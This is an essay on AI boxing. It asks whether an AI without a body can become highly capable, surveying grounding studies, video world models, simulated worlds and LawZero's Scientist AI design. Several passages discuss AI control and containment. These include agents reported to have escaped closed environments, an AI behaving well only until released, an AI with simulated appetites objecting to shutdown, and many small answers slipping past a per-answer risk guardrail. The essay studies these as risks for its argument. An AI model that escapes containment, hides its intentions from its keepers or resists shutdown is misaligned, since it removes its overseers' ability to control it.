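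Some philosophers would deny that Zoe thinks, because they hold that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's connections to its surroundings. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, but he doesn't conclude that they think. He says other objections, such as that the models aren't conscious or don't intend to communicate, need separate answers.

A pure thinker could do mathematics but would do badly at anything that depends on facts about the world. Language models are in a much better position because they get data about the world through text.

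Ma and Narayanan's argument depends on their definition of intelligence, which has four parts:

- Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others. Symbols have no value in themselves, so an agent needs grounding to have preferences.
- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models learned to predict text from text.
- Understanding causes requires an environment that responds to the agent's actions in a consistent way, but the environment can be digital.
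- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves had both.

None of the four requires a presence in the physical world, so, they conclude, intelligence doesn't either.

Ma and Narayanan chose these properties because they seemed to satisfy five established definitions of intelligence. But a program that teaches itself Go seems to have all four within the game, since it has a goal, predicts what will happen, finds out what its moves lead to and improves with practice. Hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent, because it lacks breadth. One of the five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, requires an agent to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", which the four properties don't guarantee.

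The same gap appears in their reply to the objection that a mind needs a body to develop physical intuition, such as a feel for how a stack of plates will fall. They answer that an agent in a digital world does not need this intuition. That is reasonable for intelligence in some minimal sense, but a superintelligence has to outperform people in virtually all domains of interest, including surgery and plumbing.

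Their better answer is that an AI could learn physical intuition from enough images and sound. They admit that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expected that AI would probably arise first with a body. They seem to have conceded too much there, because the most capable AI systems so far have developed without one.

### How well a model knows a flower

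*Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (Pavlick, 2023) notes that informed people disagree about how much grounding matters even in human minds. It suggests that, without settling that question, researchers can look for concepts where grounding ought to matter and test whether language models get them wrong.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Thousands of people had already rated the words on 18 features. Seven of these, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience the thing a word names through a particular sense, such as a flower through smell. The other five measure how much they experience it by using a particular part of the body, such as the hands.

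The researchers put the same questions to four language models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models replied that they had no bodies and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers instead asked how much people experience each thing. They then checked whether a model's answers matched an individual person's as closely as two people's answers matched each other.

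| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Comparisons with no sign that the model was less like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor (movement) | 20 | 2 |

All six successes with senses and movement came from GPT-4. When the researchers compared averages, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for use of the hands, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the models had learned less about bodily experience than about feelings, but the best of them had still learned quite a lot about it.

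GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues examined whether this helped. They measured how closely people's ratings of each feature correlated with their ratings of vision. For example, things rated as highly visual also tended to be rated as easy to imagine, while ratings for taste were almost unrelated to those for vision. The more closely a feature was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

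This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not published. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can apparently reach that level without images. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about the senses. The models that had learned from images did no better than those that had learned only from text.

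Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worst on movement because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. The study measured how closely GPT-4o-mini, a small model, matched people in how it related words to one another by bodily experience. The model scored only 0.19 at first, and 0.72 after further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words.

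The model still had no body, so it had evidently lacked information that people can write down. Another version, trained only on Dutch sensory ratings, also improved on English words and even did somewhat better on movement. But training on questions and answers about the senses, rather than on ratings, helped very little. The improved models may therefore have learned as much about how people fill in such questionnaires as about what it is like to pick a flower.

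Newer models still differ from people when nobody tells them what to think about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and association with other words. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. Larger models were not reliably better.

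When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings instead, the best models came within about 0.1 of the agreement between people, and larger models did better. The models have evidently learned a good deal about how concepts relate to bodies and feelings, but it doesn't show up unprompted in their answers as it does in people's. This makes them strange in some ways, but there is no obvious reason it would stop them from becoming very capable, since a chemist who hears "justice" and thinks of "court" before "anger" is no worse at chemistry.

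### What the models can do by late 2026

A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Mathematics should be the easiest field for a mind without a body, and Chalmers's pure thinker could in principle have produced the proof.

Paid work is a broader test. Ma and Narayanan imagined a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet, with help from a person who carries out its instructions but contributes no ideas. The Remote Labor Index, a somewhat similar test, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing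 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A person can do all these projects remotely, so the index leaves out most jobs that need hands.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, including on slightly different versions of a question. They traced 73 per cent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Because these are errors of sensing, they don't show that the models need hands, though a model that could move around an object might make fewer mistakes about it.

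Robots are further behind than language models. Fellous and colleagues explain that language models take turns, while a robot has to control its movements continuously as the world around it changes. They add that people owe much of their dexterity to the enormous number of sensors in their skin, and that models which control robots directly are expensive to train, tied to particular hardware and not reliable enough.

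Brooks was right that moving around is harder than reasoning, at least for machines. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that it is easier to get computers to play chess and do mathematics than to grasp an object. But Brooks expected reasoning to be simple for a creature that could already sense and move, and machines have learned to reason very well without being able to do much of either. That counts heavily against the strong embodiment thesis. One can still defend it by pointing out that no AI yet matches people at everything, or by saying that what the models do isn't real intelligence. The first defence gets weaker as the models improve, and the second gives no reason to worry less about what a boxed AI could do.

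The weak thesis, that a body helps, has held up much better. The models still fall short mostly where this thesis predicts, and Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

### Other people's bodies

A language model has no body, but nearly all the text it is trained on comes from people who do. When a cookery writer warns that caramel will burn if you look away, she is passing on what she learned by making it. Language models have therefore learned from a vast amount of other people's physical experience.

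The success of language models shows that a system can learn from others who have bodies without having one itself, though not that intelligence could arise with no bodies anywhere. A defender of embodiment could still argue that somebody must have had a body. That may well be true, but it is no obstacle to boxing, because the keepers can give the boxed AI a library written by people who had bodies.

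Language models learn from text written by people, and that dependence would be an obstacle to the stricter box that Chalmers once proposed, in which the AI learns as little as possible about people. An AI in that box couldn't read a cookery book, so it could learn about caramel only from a simulation that included sugar. The more keepers hide from an AI to keep it harmless, the less they can infer from the success of language models about whether it will become intelligent.

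A library also lacks whatever nobody has written down, including much of the tacit knowledge that novices in the virus laboratory were missing. A superintelligence would have to work it out or ask people for it.

### Practice in software

Predicting text is passive learning, but it is now only the first stage of training. In later stages, a model might have to write a program that sorts a list of names. A computer runs the program and tests whether it works, and the training method then makes the choices that led to success more likely. Ma and Narayanan cite early versions in which a model produced its own solutions and an automatic check determined which ones it learned from. The method also suits mathematics, because a computer can check every line of a formal proof.

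A model that runs programs during training learns by intervention, as Paolo and colleagues said an agent should, although it does so by changing files. Control of other computers counts as a manipulator, so such a model has manipulators even if their effects never leave a sealed machine.

The models of late 2026 are therefore poor evidence about what an AI could learn with senses alone. Nobody knows how good they would be if they had only predicted text. They are much better evidence that an AI could become very capable inside a box, as long as the box contains a computer to practise on. In the terms of the argument from embodiment, they learned by acting in a world made of software.

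Practice may also explain why language models' abilities are so uneven. A model can attempt a million programming problems and have each answer checked within seconds. A robot learning to fold shirts has to handle a real shirt on every attempt, and someone may have to crumple it again before the next one. If this is the main reason robotics lags, then what the models lack is fast, plentiful feedback about the physical world, and a good enough simulation might provide it.

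Letting a model learn by running programs makes the box less strict. In 2026, developers reported that agents had got out of closed environments where they could run programs. A machine that only received text would have had far fewer ways to cause trouble.

### Hunger, doubt and safety

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues distinguish external embodiment (interacting with the world) from internal embodiment (keeping track of one's own internal state). People constantly register hunger, temperature and tiredness, and regulate themselves accordingly. Language models have nothing equivalent, and giving one control of a robot arm wouldn't change that. This argument for embodiment has little to do with whether an AI can become intelligent.

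Kadambi and colleagues think this makes AI less safe. One of them, Marco Iacoboni, says in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* that an AI without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors", resist manipulation or behave consistently. They also cite simulated agents that helped each other only when researchers linked the agents' internal states so that one's need affected the other.

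Kadambi and colleagues' best-known illustration is a picture of a few dots placed at the joints of a human body. People recognise a person at once, but one version of Google's Gemini identified the dots as a constellation. Later models did better, though every model the researchers tried failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence for their claim about safety. A model that can't recognise a tilted figure may just need training on more tilted figures. The researchers themselves expect more training to help, and it isn't obvious what hunger would add to it.

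The proposal could make a boxed AI more dangerous. One of its suggested tests requires an AI to keep simulated variables such as energy and temperature steady, by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicts with its task. An AI that puts its own energy supply first has a reason to object when its keepers turn off the power. Paolo and colleagues go further and say embodied agents should "prioritize their continued existence" as well as their ties to people.

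Giving an AI a signal that tracks its own uncertainty is much less risky than giving it a simulated appetite. According to UCLA Health, the internal variables wouldn't have to copy biology and could track things like uncertainty and confidence. An oracle that reliably marked its doubtful answers would be more useful to its gatekeeper, and engineers could add this ability to a sealed machine without giving it a body or opening another channel.

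## Learning from video and in simulated worlds

An AI that isn't allowed to act on the physical world could still get something like experience of it by watching video or controlling a simulated body. Engineers have tried both, mainly to build better robots, and their results give a rough idea of how much a machine can learn before it moves anything real.

### Filling in the hidden parts of a video

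*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that first learns only by watching video. The training program cuts a short clip into small patches and removes many of them. One network, the encoder, turns the remaining patches into lists of numbers, called a representation. Another network, the predictor, guesses the representation of the missing patches. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip, and training brings the guesses closer to the representation that this copy produces for the missing patches.

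The model guesses a representation of the missing parts of a video rather than their pixels, because nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be a second from now. A representation can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball that flies past them. But it could also leave out everything. The encoder could produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the guesses perfectly accurate but useless. To discourage this, training never adjusts the copy directly to make the guessing easier. Instead, the copy's settings are a running average of the encoder's earlier settings, so they change slowly.

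V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, which Yann LeCun, a co-author and a pioneer of neural networks, often puts at about 16,000 hours.

After this stage, the researchers trained a small extra network on labelled kitchen videos to predict what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the best earlier system. Forecasting what people will do belongs to the level Pearl calls seeing. Assran and colleagues note that the model's predictions don't yet account for the effects of an agent's own actions.

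### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

For the second stage, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. They call this video "unlabeled" because they didn't use any information about what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. But each frame came with seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and how far it was open. The change in these numbers between frames served as the action. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and the action.

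A researcher gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the finished result, such as a cup on another part of the table. The program predicts the outcome of 800 possible movements, picks the ones that come closest to the goal, and refines them over ten rounds. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Choosing each movement takes about 16 seconds.

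Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
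| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Octo had learned from over a million recordings of robots. V-JEPA 2 did better with far less action data, but the two systems choose their movements differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of V-JEPA 2's advantage came from watching video.

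Gripping caused most of the trouble. Slightly inaccurate movements made the arm miss the rim of the cup, and the box fitted between the fingers only if they were wide open. Longer tasks were difficult because prediction errors add up, so for picking up an object and putting it down, the researchers supplied two pictures of intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well, because the system has to work out from the picture which way the arm will go, and the base of the robot was often out of view.

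V-JEPA 2 learned from video and from recordings of people operating a robot arm, without moving anything itself. When it first controlled an arm, it reached every position the researchers set and grasped a cup in most attempts. Keepers therefore can't assume that an AI trained without a robot arm or other manipulator would be unable to use one if it gained access.

### Practising inside a world model

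In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave their agent Dreamer 4 a much longer task. It had to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, having never played the game during training. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and iron for better tools, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

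Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, in three steps:

1. It learned a world model, which predicts the next frames of the game from the previous ones and the player's actions.
2. It learned to imitate what the players did in each of 20 smaller tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to predict when a task was complete.
3. It practised. Starting from a moment in the recordings, it chose actions, and the world model produced the frames that would follow. Training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected, but kept the agent fairly close to the players' habits.

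Dreamer 4 then played the real game 1,000 times, for an hour each, with the researchers setting the order of the smaller tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of the games, an iron one in 29 per cent, and got a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. An earlier OpenAI agent, which had imitated players in 270,000 hours of video, rarely got further than making sticks. The advantage of practice over imitation was largest at the hardest stages.

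People also tried playing inside the world model, where they could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

This kind of practice improves skill without supplying new facts. If no player in the recordings ever poured water on lava, the world model's prediction of what would happen is only a guess, and practising on that guess won't correct it.

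The diamond agent used the recorded actions for all 2,541 hours of video. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but removed most of the actions, and measured how well the world model could predict the effects of pressing a key. With actions for 100 hours, the model achieved 85 per cent of the improvement that having all the actions gave over having none on one measure of picture quality, and all of that improvement on another. With ten hours, the figures were 53 and 75 per cent.

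The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to new places. Minecraft has two other regions, one full of lava and one of black towers, which look nothing like the ordinary landscape. A model given action data only for the ordinary landscape, and plain video of the rest, achieved 76 and 80 per cent in those regions. Apparently it doesn't have to relearn in each region that a certain key moves the player forwards.

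### What watching leaves out

The strongest successor to V-JEPA 2 uses over 100 times as much action data as V-JEPA 2 did. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot, on top of an encoder that had learned from video. Given a picture of the finished job but none of the intermediate stages, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and put it down elsewhere in 27 per cent.

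The models acquired skills in a consistent order as computing increased. They first learned to move the arm to a position, then to do so without dropping an object, then to go round an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target. Pushing took about 100 times as much computing as the first skill. Zholus and colleagues think that their models have learned nearly all they can from these recordings and that further progress will probably require more varied data from robots at work.

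In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) improved the video encoder and again trained the predictor on recordings of the same kind of arm. Success at grasping a cup rose from 60 to 80 per cent, but with ten trials each, that could easily be luck. The remaining failures are more informative, because the system located objects correctly but closed the gripper too early or loosened it on the way. Video shows where a hand moves much better than how firmly it grips.

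How much a model learns from video also depends on the training method. *DreamDojo* (2026) compares several ways of preparing a robot's world model with video of people. Training the model only to predict what comes next brought a marginal benefit, perhaps because it had already learned from a great deal of other video. The results were much better when the system also inferred "latent actions" from the video, short codes for whatever changed between one frame and the next. These results were close to those obtained with real measurements of people's hand movements, so the model got most of the benefit of action data from video alone.

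Dyna Robotics (2026) has taken this furthest, training its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of video filmed from the point of view of people doing things. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company tested the model on 39 tasks with two-armed robots before giving it any robot data, and every score improved as the amount of video grew. On another 14 tasks, after some training with robots, the overall score was 20 per cent with 1,000 hours of video and 53 per cent with a million.

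One task was turning a key in a lockbox. Models trained on up to 100,000 hours of video never succeeded, while the one trained on a million hours succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Keepers who tested a boxed AI early in its training could easily conclude that it would never learn such a skill.

| System | Video | Recordings with actions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1,000,000 hours | Under 62 hours |
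| RoboJEPA | Starts from an encoder that learned from video | 6,692 hours |
| Dreamer 4, prediction test | 2,541 hours | 100 hours for most of the benefit |
| Dreamer 4, diamond agent | 2,541 hours | All 2,541 hours |
| DYNA-2, before robot training | Over 1,000,000 hours | No robot recordings |

These numbers don't show which system learns most efficiently. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) warns against such comparisons, because researchers count hours differently and train on different kinds of data.

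Still, action data seems to serve several purposes. One is to teach a machine what effects its commands have, which may take only tens of hours of data. *ZimaBlue* (2026) takes the same approach of first learning from video how the world moves, then using a smaller amount of action data to apply this to one robot. Another purpose is to teach the details of contact, such as how to close a gripper, for which thousands of hours have not been enough.

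A world model needs further correction as the agent practising inside it changes its behaviour. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that errors then build up along whatever path the agent takes. World-VLA-Loop, one of the methods in that survey, applies practice like Dreamer's to robots. It updates the world model with records of the robot controller's latest behaviour, because a fixed model fails most often in the situations that a changed controller gets into. Someone has to run the robot in the real world to collect these records.

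None of these jobs requires the AI itself to act during training. Operators can steer the arms, record the results and carry the recordings into the box. The need for action data therefore makes a boxed AI more expensive to train, but its keepers don't have to give it manipulators.

### Worlds that reveal nothing of ours

A simulated body would let the AI act for itself. In the leakproof virtual worlds that Chalmers proposed, AIs could develop by acting without knowing whom or what to attack. Such a world keeps most of the benefits of embodiment, since the designers can make a simulated stone as hard to lift as they want.

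The engineer Jacob Cannell described a later version in *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022). A "simbox" is a simulated world used as a sealed test site. It might resemble a historical or fantasy video game where nobody has invented computers, so its inhabitants would have little reason to think of simulations. The designers would watch how the AIs treated one another and keep improving the design until it reliably produced AIs that cared about others. Cannell was thinking of AIs with roughly human abilities and designs modelled on the brain, and a simple world might be enough to convince them.

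Secrecy makes the test safer and also more meaningful, because an AI that knows people are deciding whether to let it out has a reason to behave well until they release it.

### The bind

An AI from a simulated world without human knowledge would be of little use to people. If its keepers gave it a medical library to make it more useful, it would also learn from the library that it had keepers.

Cannell's proposal partly avoids this, because a simbox is meant to test a design rather than to produce an adviser. Engineers could then use a design that passed to train a new AI on real books. But that AI would learn from very different information, including the fact that people made it and can turn it off, so kindness towards fellow villagers in the simbox is only moderate evidence of how the new AI would treat people.

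A richer world has the opposite problem, because even without books, the height of its stairs and the shape of its door handles would reveal a good deal about the bodies of the people who designed them. Yudkowsky's story about the changing stars describes what might follow. The people in it live in a simulation and work out a great deal about its makers from a few pictures.

As simulated worlds have become better for training robots, it has become harder to use them to hide facts about our world from an AI. Programmers used to write virtual worlds by hand and could decide what to put in them. The most realistic ones now come from models trained on video of the real world, and such a model has very probably learned about shop signs, uniforms and people looking at phones.

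A compromise would be to simulate our physics but leave out the people. The AI could then learn to build bridges and might give useful advice about them. But it could learn only what the simulation's programmers knew or its recordings showed, so it couldn't find out whether a new alloy cracks in the cold.

Skills learned in a simulation may not transfer to the real world either. In Minecraft, a tree stays up after a player cuts through the trunk, so an AI that had learned to cut down trees there would be a danger to people nearby when it cut down a real one. An agent that practises for long enough may also discover tricks that depend on errors in the simulation.

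Some skills learned in simulation do transfer to the real world. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), co-authored by Hafner, the inventor of Dreamer, a four-legged robot learned to trot and gallop in simulation and then did both on a real floor. The simulated body was a good substitute for the real one because the researchers had first measured how the real motors responded and built this into the simulation. They also varied the simulated physics at random so that the robot couldn't rely on details that might be wrong.

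### A penguin on the floor

Some researchers doubt that an AI needs either substitute. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, posted in July 2026, Spinelli and Martins put OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 in charge of a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. They say the model had learned only from text and images and had never had a body, even a simulated one. After each picture, it could tell the robot to go forwards, go backwards or turn. Its task was to find and touch a toy penguin.

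The robot touched the penguin in four out of five trials and got stuck on a table leg in the other. When the robot drove so far forward that a penguin on its left went out of view, GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin was now further to the left and turned that way. The researchers then asked GPT-5.1 to knock the penguin over. After bumping into it, GPT-5.1 reversed to check whether the penguin had fallen, and tried again because it hadn't. It succeeded in two of five trials, failed to topple the penguin in one, and never found it in the other two.

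Spinelli and Martins say this challenges the view that such abilities require a body. The result does count against the claim that a system without a body can't keep track of where things are. But four successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 28 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5.1's training to rule out practice in simulated worlds. The task also needed no delicate movement, which is where the robot arms had most trouble.

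LeCun doesn't think language models will reach human-level intelligence by learning from text. He thinks a machine can learn to understand the world, and even act in it, largely by observation, as the opening of *V-JEPA 2* puts it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he distinguished between watching passively, choosing where to look, watching somebody else act, moving one's own viewpoint, and acting on things oneself, and left open how much a machine could learn from each. The results with the robot arms suggest that a machine can learn a lot by watching somebody else act.

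Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, agrees that words are not enough but puts more weight on space and interaction. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she argued that AI needs "spatial intelligence" and that world models should generate consistent three-dimensional worlds that respond to actions. LeCun's approach is designed to discard detail that it can't predict, whereas Li wants worlds complete enough for people and robots to move around in.

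One of GPT-5.1's mistakes supports Li's view. After the penguin went out of view on the left, the model headed for a different toy penguin far away on the right, as if the first had crossed the room. A system with a lasting map of the room should not make that mistake. GPT-5.1 also tended to approach the penguin in a spiral instead of turning to face it first, which suggests that it was poor at predicting the results of its own movements, as LeCun would expect.

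LeCun's view is more convenient for someone designing a box, because video can go into a sealed machine and nothing has to come out. Li's view would also require a simulated world, and it would be difficult to decide what to put in it. If Spinelli and Martins are right, the designers may need neither video nor a simulated world, but they would also have to assume that any sufficiently capable language model could steer a robot the first time somebody connected it to one. A test of a model from late 2026, with a hundred trials and something breakable to pick up, would be much more informative.

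## An AI designed to observe and not to act

If an AI can learn to control a robot arm by watching recordings, taking its arm away won't stop it from using another one later. Some researchers would therefore rather build an AI that has no goals to pursue. The fullest current design is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award in 2018, now directs research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the system.

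LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as something with intelligence, goals and a range of available actions. A box takes away most of those actions. Scientist AI would have few actions and no goals, but as much intelligence as possible.

Bengio thinks today's language models pick up goals in two ways. They imitate text written by people who have goals, such as staying alive, and later training rewards them for answers that get good results or please people. Removing these goals may be hard, so he wants to train an AI that never acquires them.

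Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain an already complete superintelligence. They propose to "train the AI within the box" instead. Their box keeps out only information about what happens after people use the AI's answers. It lets in any amount of other information about people, which Chalmers wanted to prevent, and it lets answers out. So if the AI did acquire goals, this box would hold it less securely than the metal cage and explosives that Armstrong imagined.

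The AI also learns passively, from a fixed set of records, so the design can work only if an AI can become very capable without acting on the world during training.

### From text to a guarded answer

Engineers would start by using a program to label each piece of text in the training data as either an observation or a "communication act". Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems would be observations. Everything else would be a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would be recorded as something Ptolemy wrote, which is true even though the claim is false.

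Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claims, while a system trained on labelled records would only learn more about the people who make them. This depends on good labelling. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling program must do but don't yet provide one.

Outside science and mathematics, most records are only claims. Historians can't measure a king's reasons for going to war, for example, and have to rely on what people wrote about them. So when a record reports that somebody made a claim, training also makes the system estimate how likely the claim is to be true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the person made it. If many unconnected witnesses agree, the simplest explanation is usually that they are right. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an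 assumption that engineers will have to test. It could fail where everybody shares the same mistake.

The system's central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for instance, it might output 0.05. The network is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives based on all the records. As in Solomonoff induction, simpler theories start with more weight. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so training only moves the network towards them. For difficult questions, another program called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

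Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on the data and the starting assumptions, and not on the effects those answers might have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

The last part is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code called the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate the risk of a harm the designers have specified, with and without the answer. If releasing the answer would increase the risk too much, the user receives "noprediction" instead. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates that the steps have a 55 per cent chance of working and that telling the user this has a 30 per cent chance of leading to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

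The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so going from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as going from 1 to 2 per cent. But if 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, too little to trigger the guardrail, together they raise it by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into one of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a limit on each answer doesn't limit the total, and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget.

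### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of the Predictor's answers on the world, whether real or expected, must not influence which version of the Predictor training produces. Training can penalize a version for giving the wrong probabilities on the fixed records, but it can't reward one for making something happen.

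Engineers could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose they have two versions that fit the records equally well, so they release both for a month and keep the one whose forecasts are more accurate. A version that influences people could have made its own forecasts come true, and the engineers would then have selected the Predictor for its influence. Under the rule, they can add the month's events to the records for a later round of training, but they can't use them to choose between the two versions.

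The Predictor can still forecast consequences, such as how many people would fall ill if a city stopped treating its water. It would learn to do this from records of past events.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If we swap future outcomes that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely, such as heads and tails in every future coin toss, training must work in the same way as before, so it can't favour a Predictor for bringing about heads.

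Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. They illustrate what it prevents with a number that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts. A Predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and a war, for example, has no obvious mirror image that is equally likely.

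### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

Suppose customers withdraw their money from a bank when they expect others to do so. If announcing a 5 per cent chance of a bank run makes the chance 5 per cent, and announcing 95 per cent makes it 95 per cent, both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to announce. If engineers rewarded an AI for accurate forecasts, it might even learn to cause a run, provided it could announce one convincingly enough to make it certain.

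In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Scaffold makes this choice, not the Predictor, using a written rule that people can inspect. For each possible announcement *q*, the Predictor estimates *f*(*q*), the chance of a run if the system announced *q*. A forecast is consistent if *f*(*q*) = *q*, which is true here of both 5 and 95 per cent. If the rule is to prefer the consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm, the Scaffold announces 5 per cent.

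Sometimes any forecast would become wrong once people heard it. Suppose drivers avoid a road if they hear that the chance of a traffic jam is at least 50 per cent. The chance is 90 per cent if they use the road and 10 per cent if they avoid it. Any forecast will then be wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The Scaffold can give the forecast with the smallest error, in this case 50 per cent, or withhold the forecast.

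LawZero's researchers have suggested several ways to handle the problem. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the AI could make forecasts as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. This avoids the choice, but the forecast may become wrong once anyone hears it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the least certain forecast. That doesn't help in the bank example, because forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent are equally certain.

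Choosing the less harmful forecast settles the matter only by giving the system the goal of avoiding bank runs. That goal is much better written in code that auditors can read than hidden in a network, but somebody still has to decide on it, and few cases are as easy as a bank run. An election forecast might help either candidate, and the 2025 proposal would have a guardrail withhold it.

The Predictor also has to estimate *f*(*q*) correctly. This is hard because announcing a forecast is an intervention, and the records will contain few cases in which a trusted AI announced different chances of the same event. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small examples and adding the results to the training data.

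### What the 2026 theorem proves

The theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that at every stage of training:

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*

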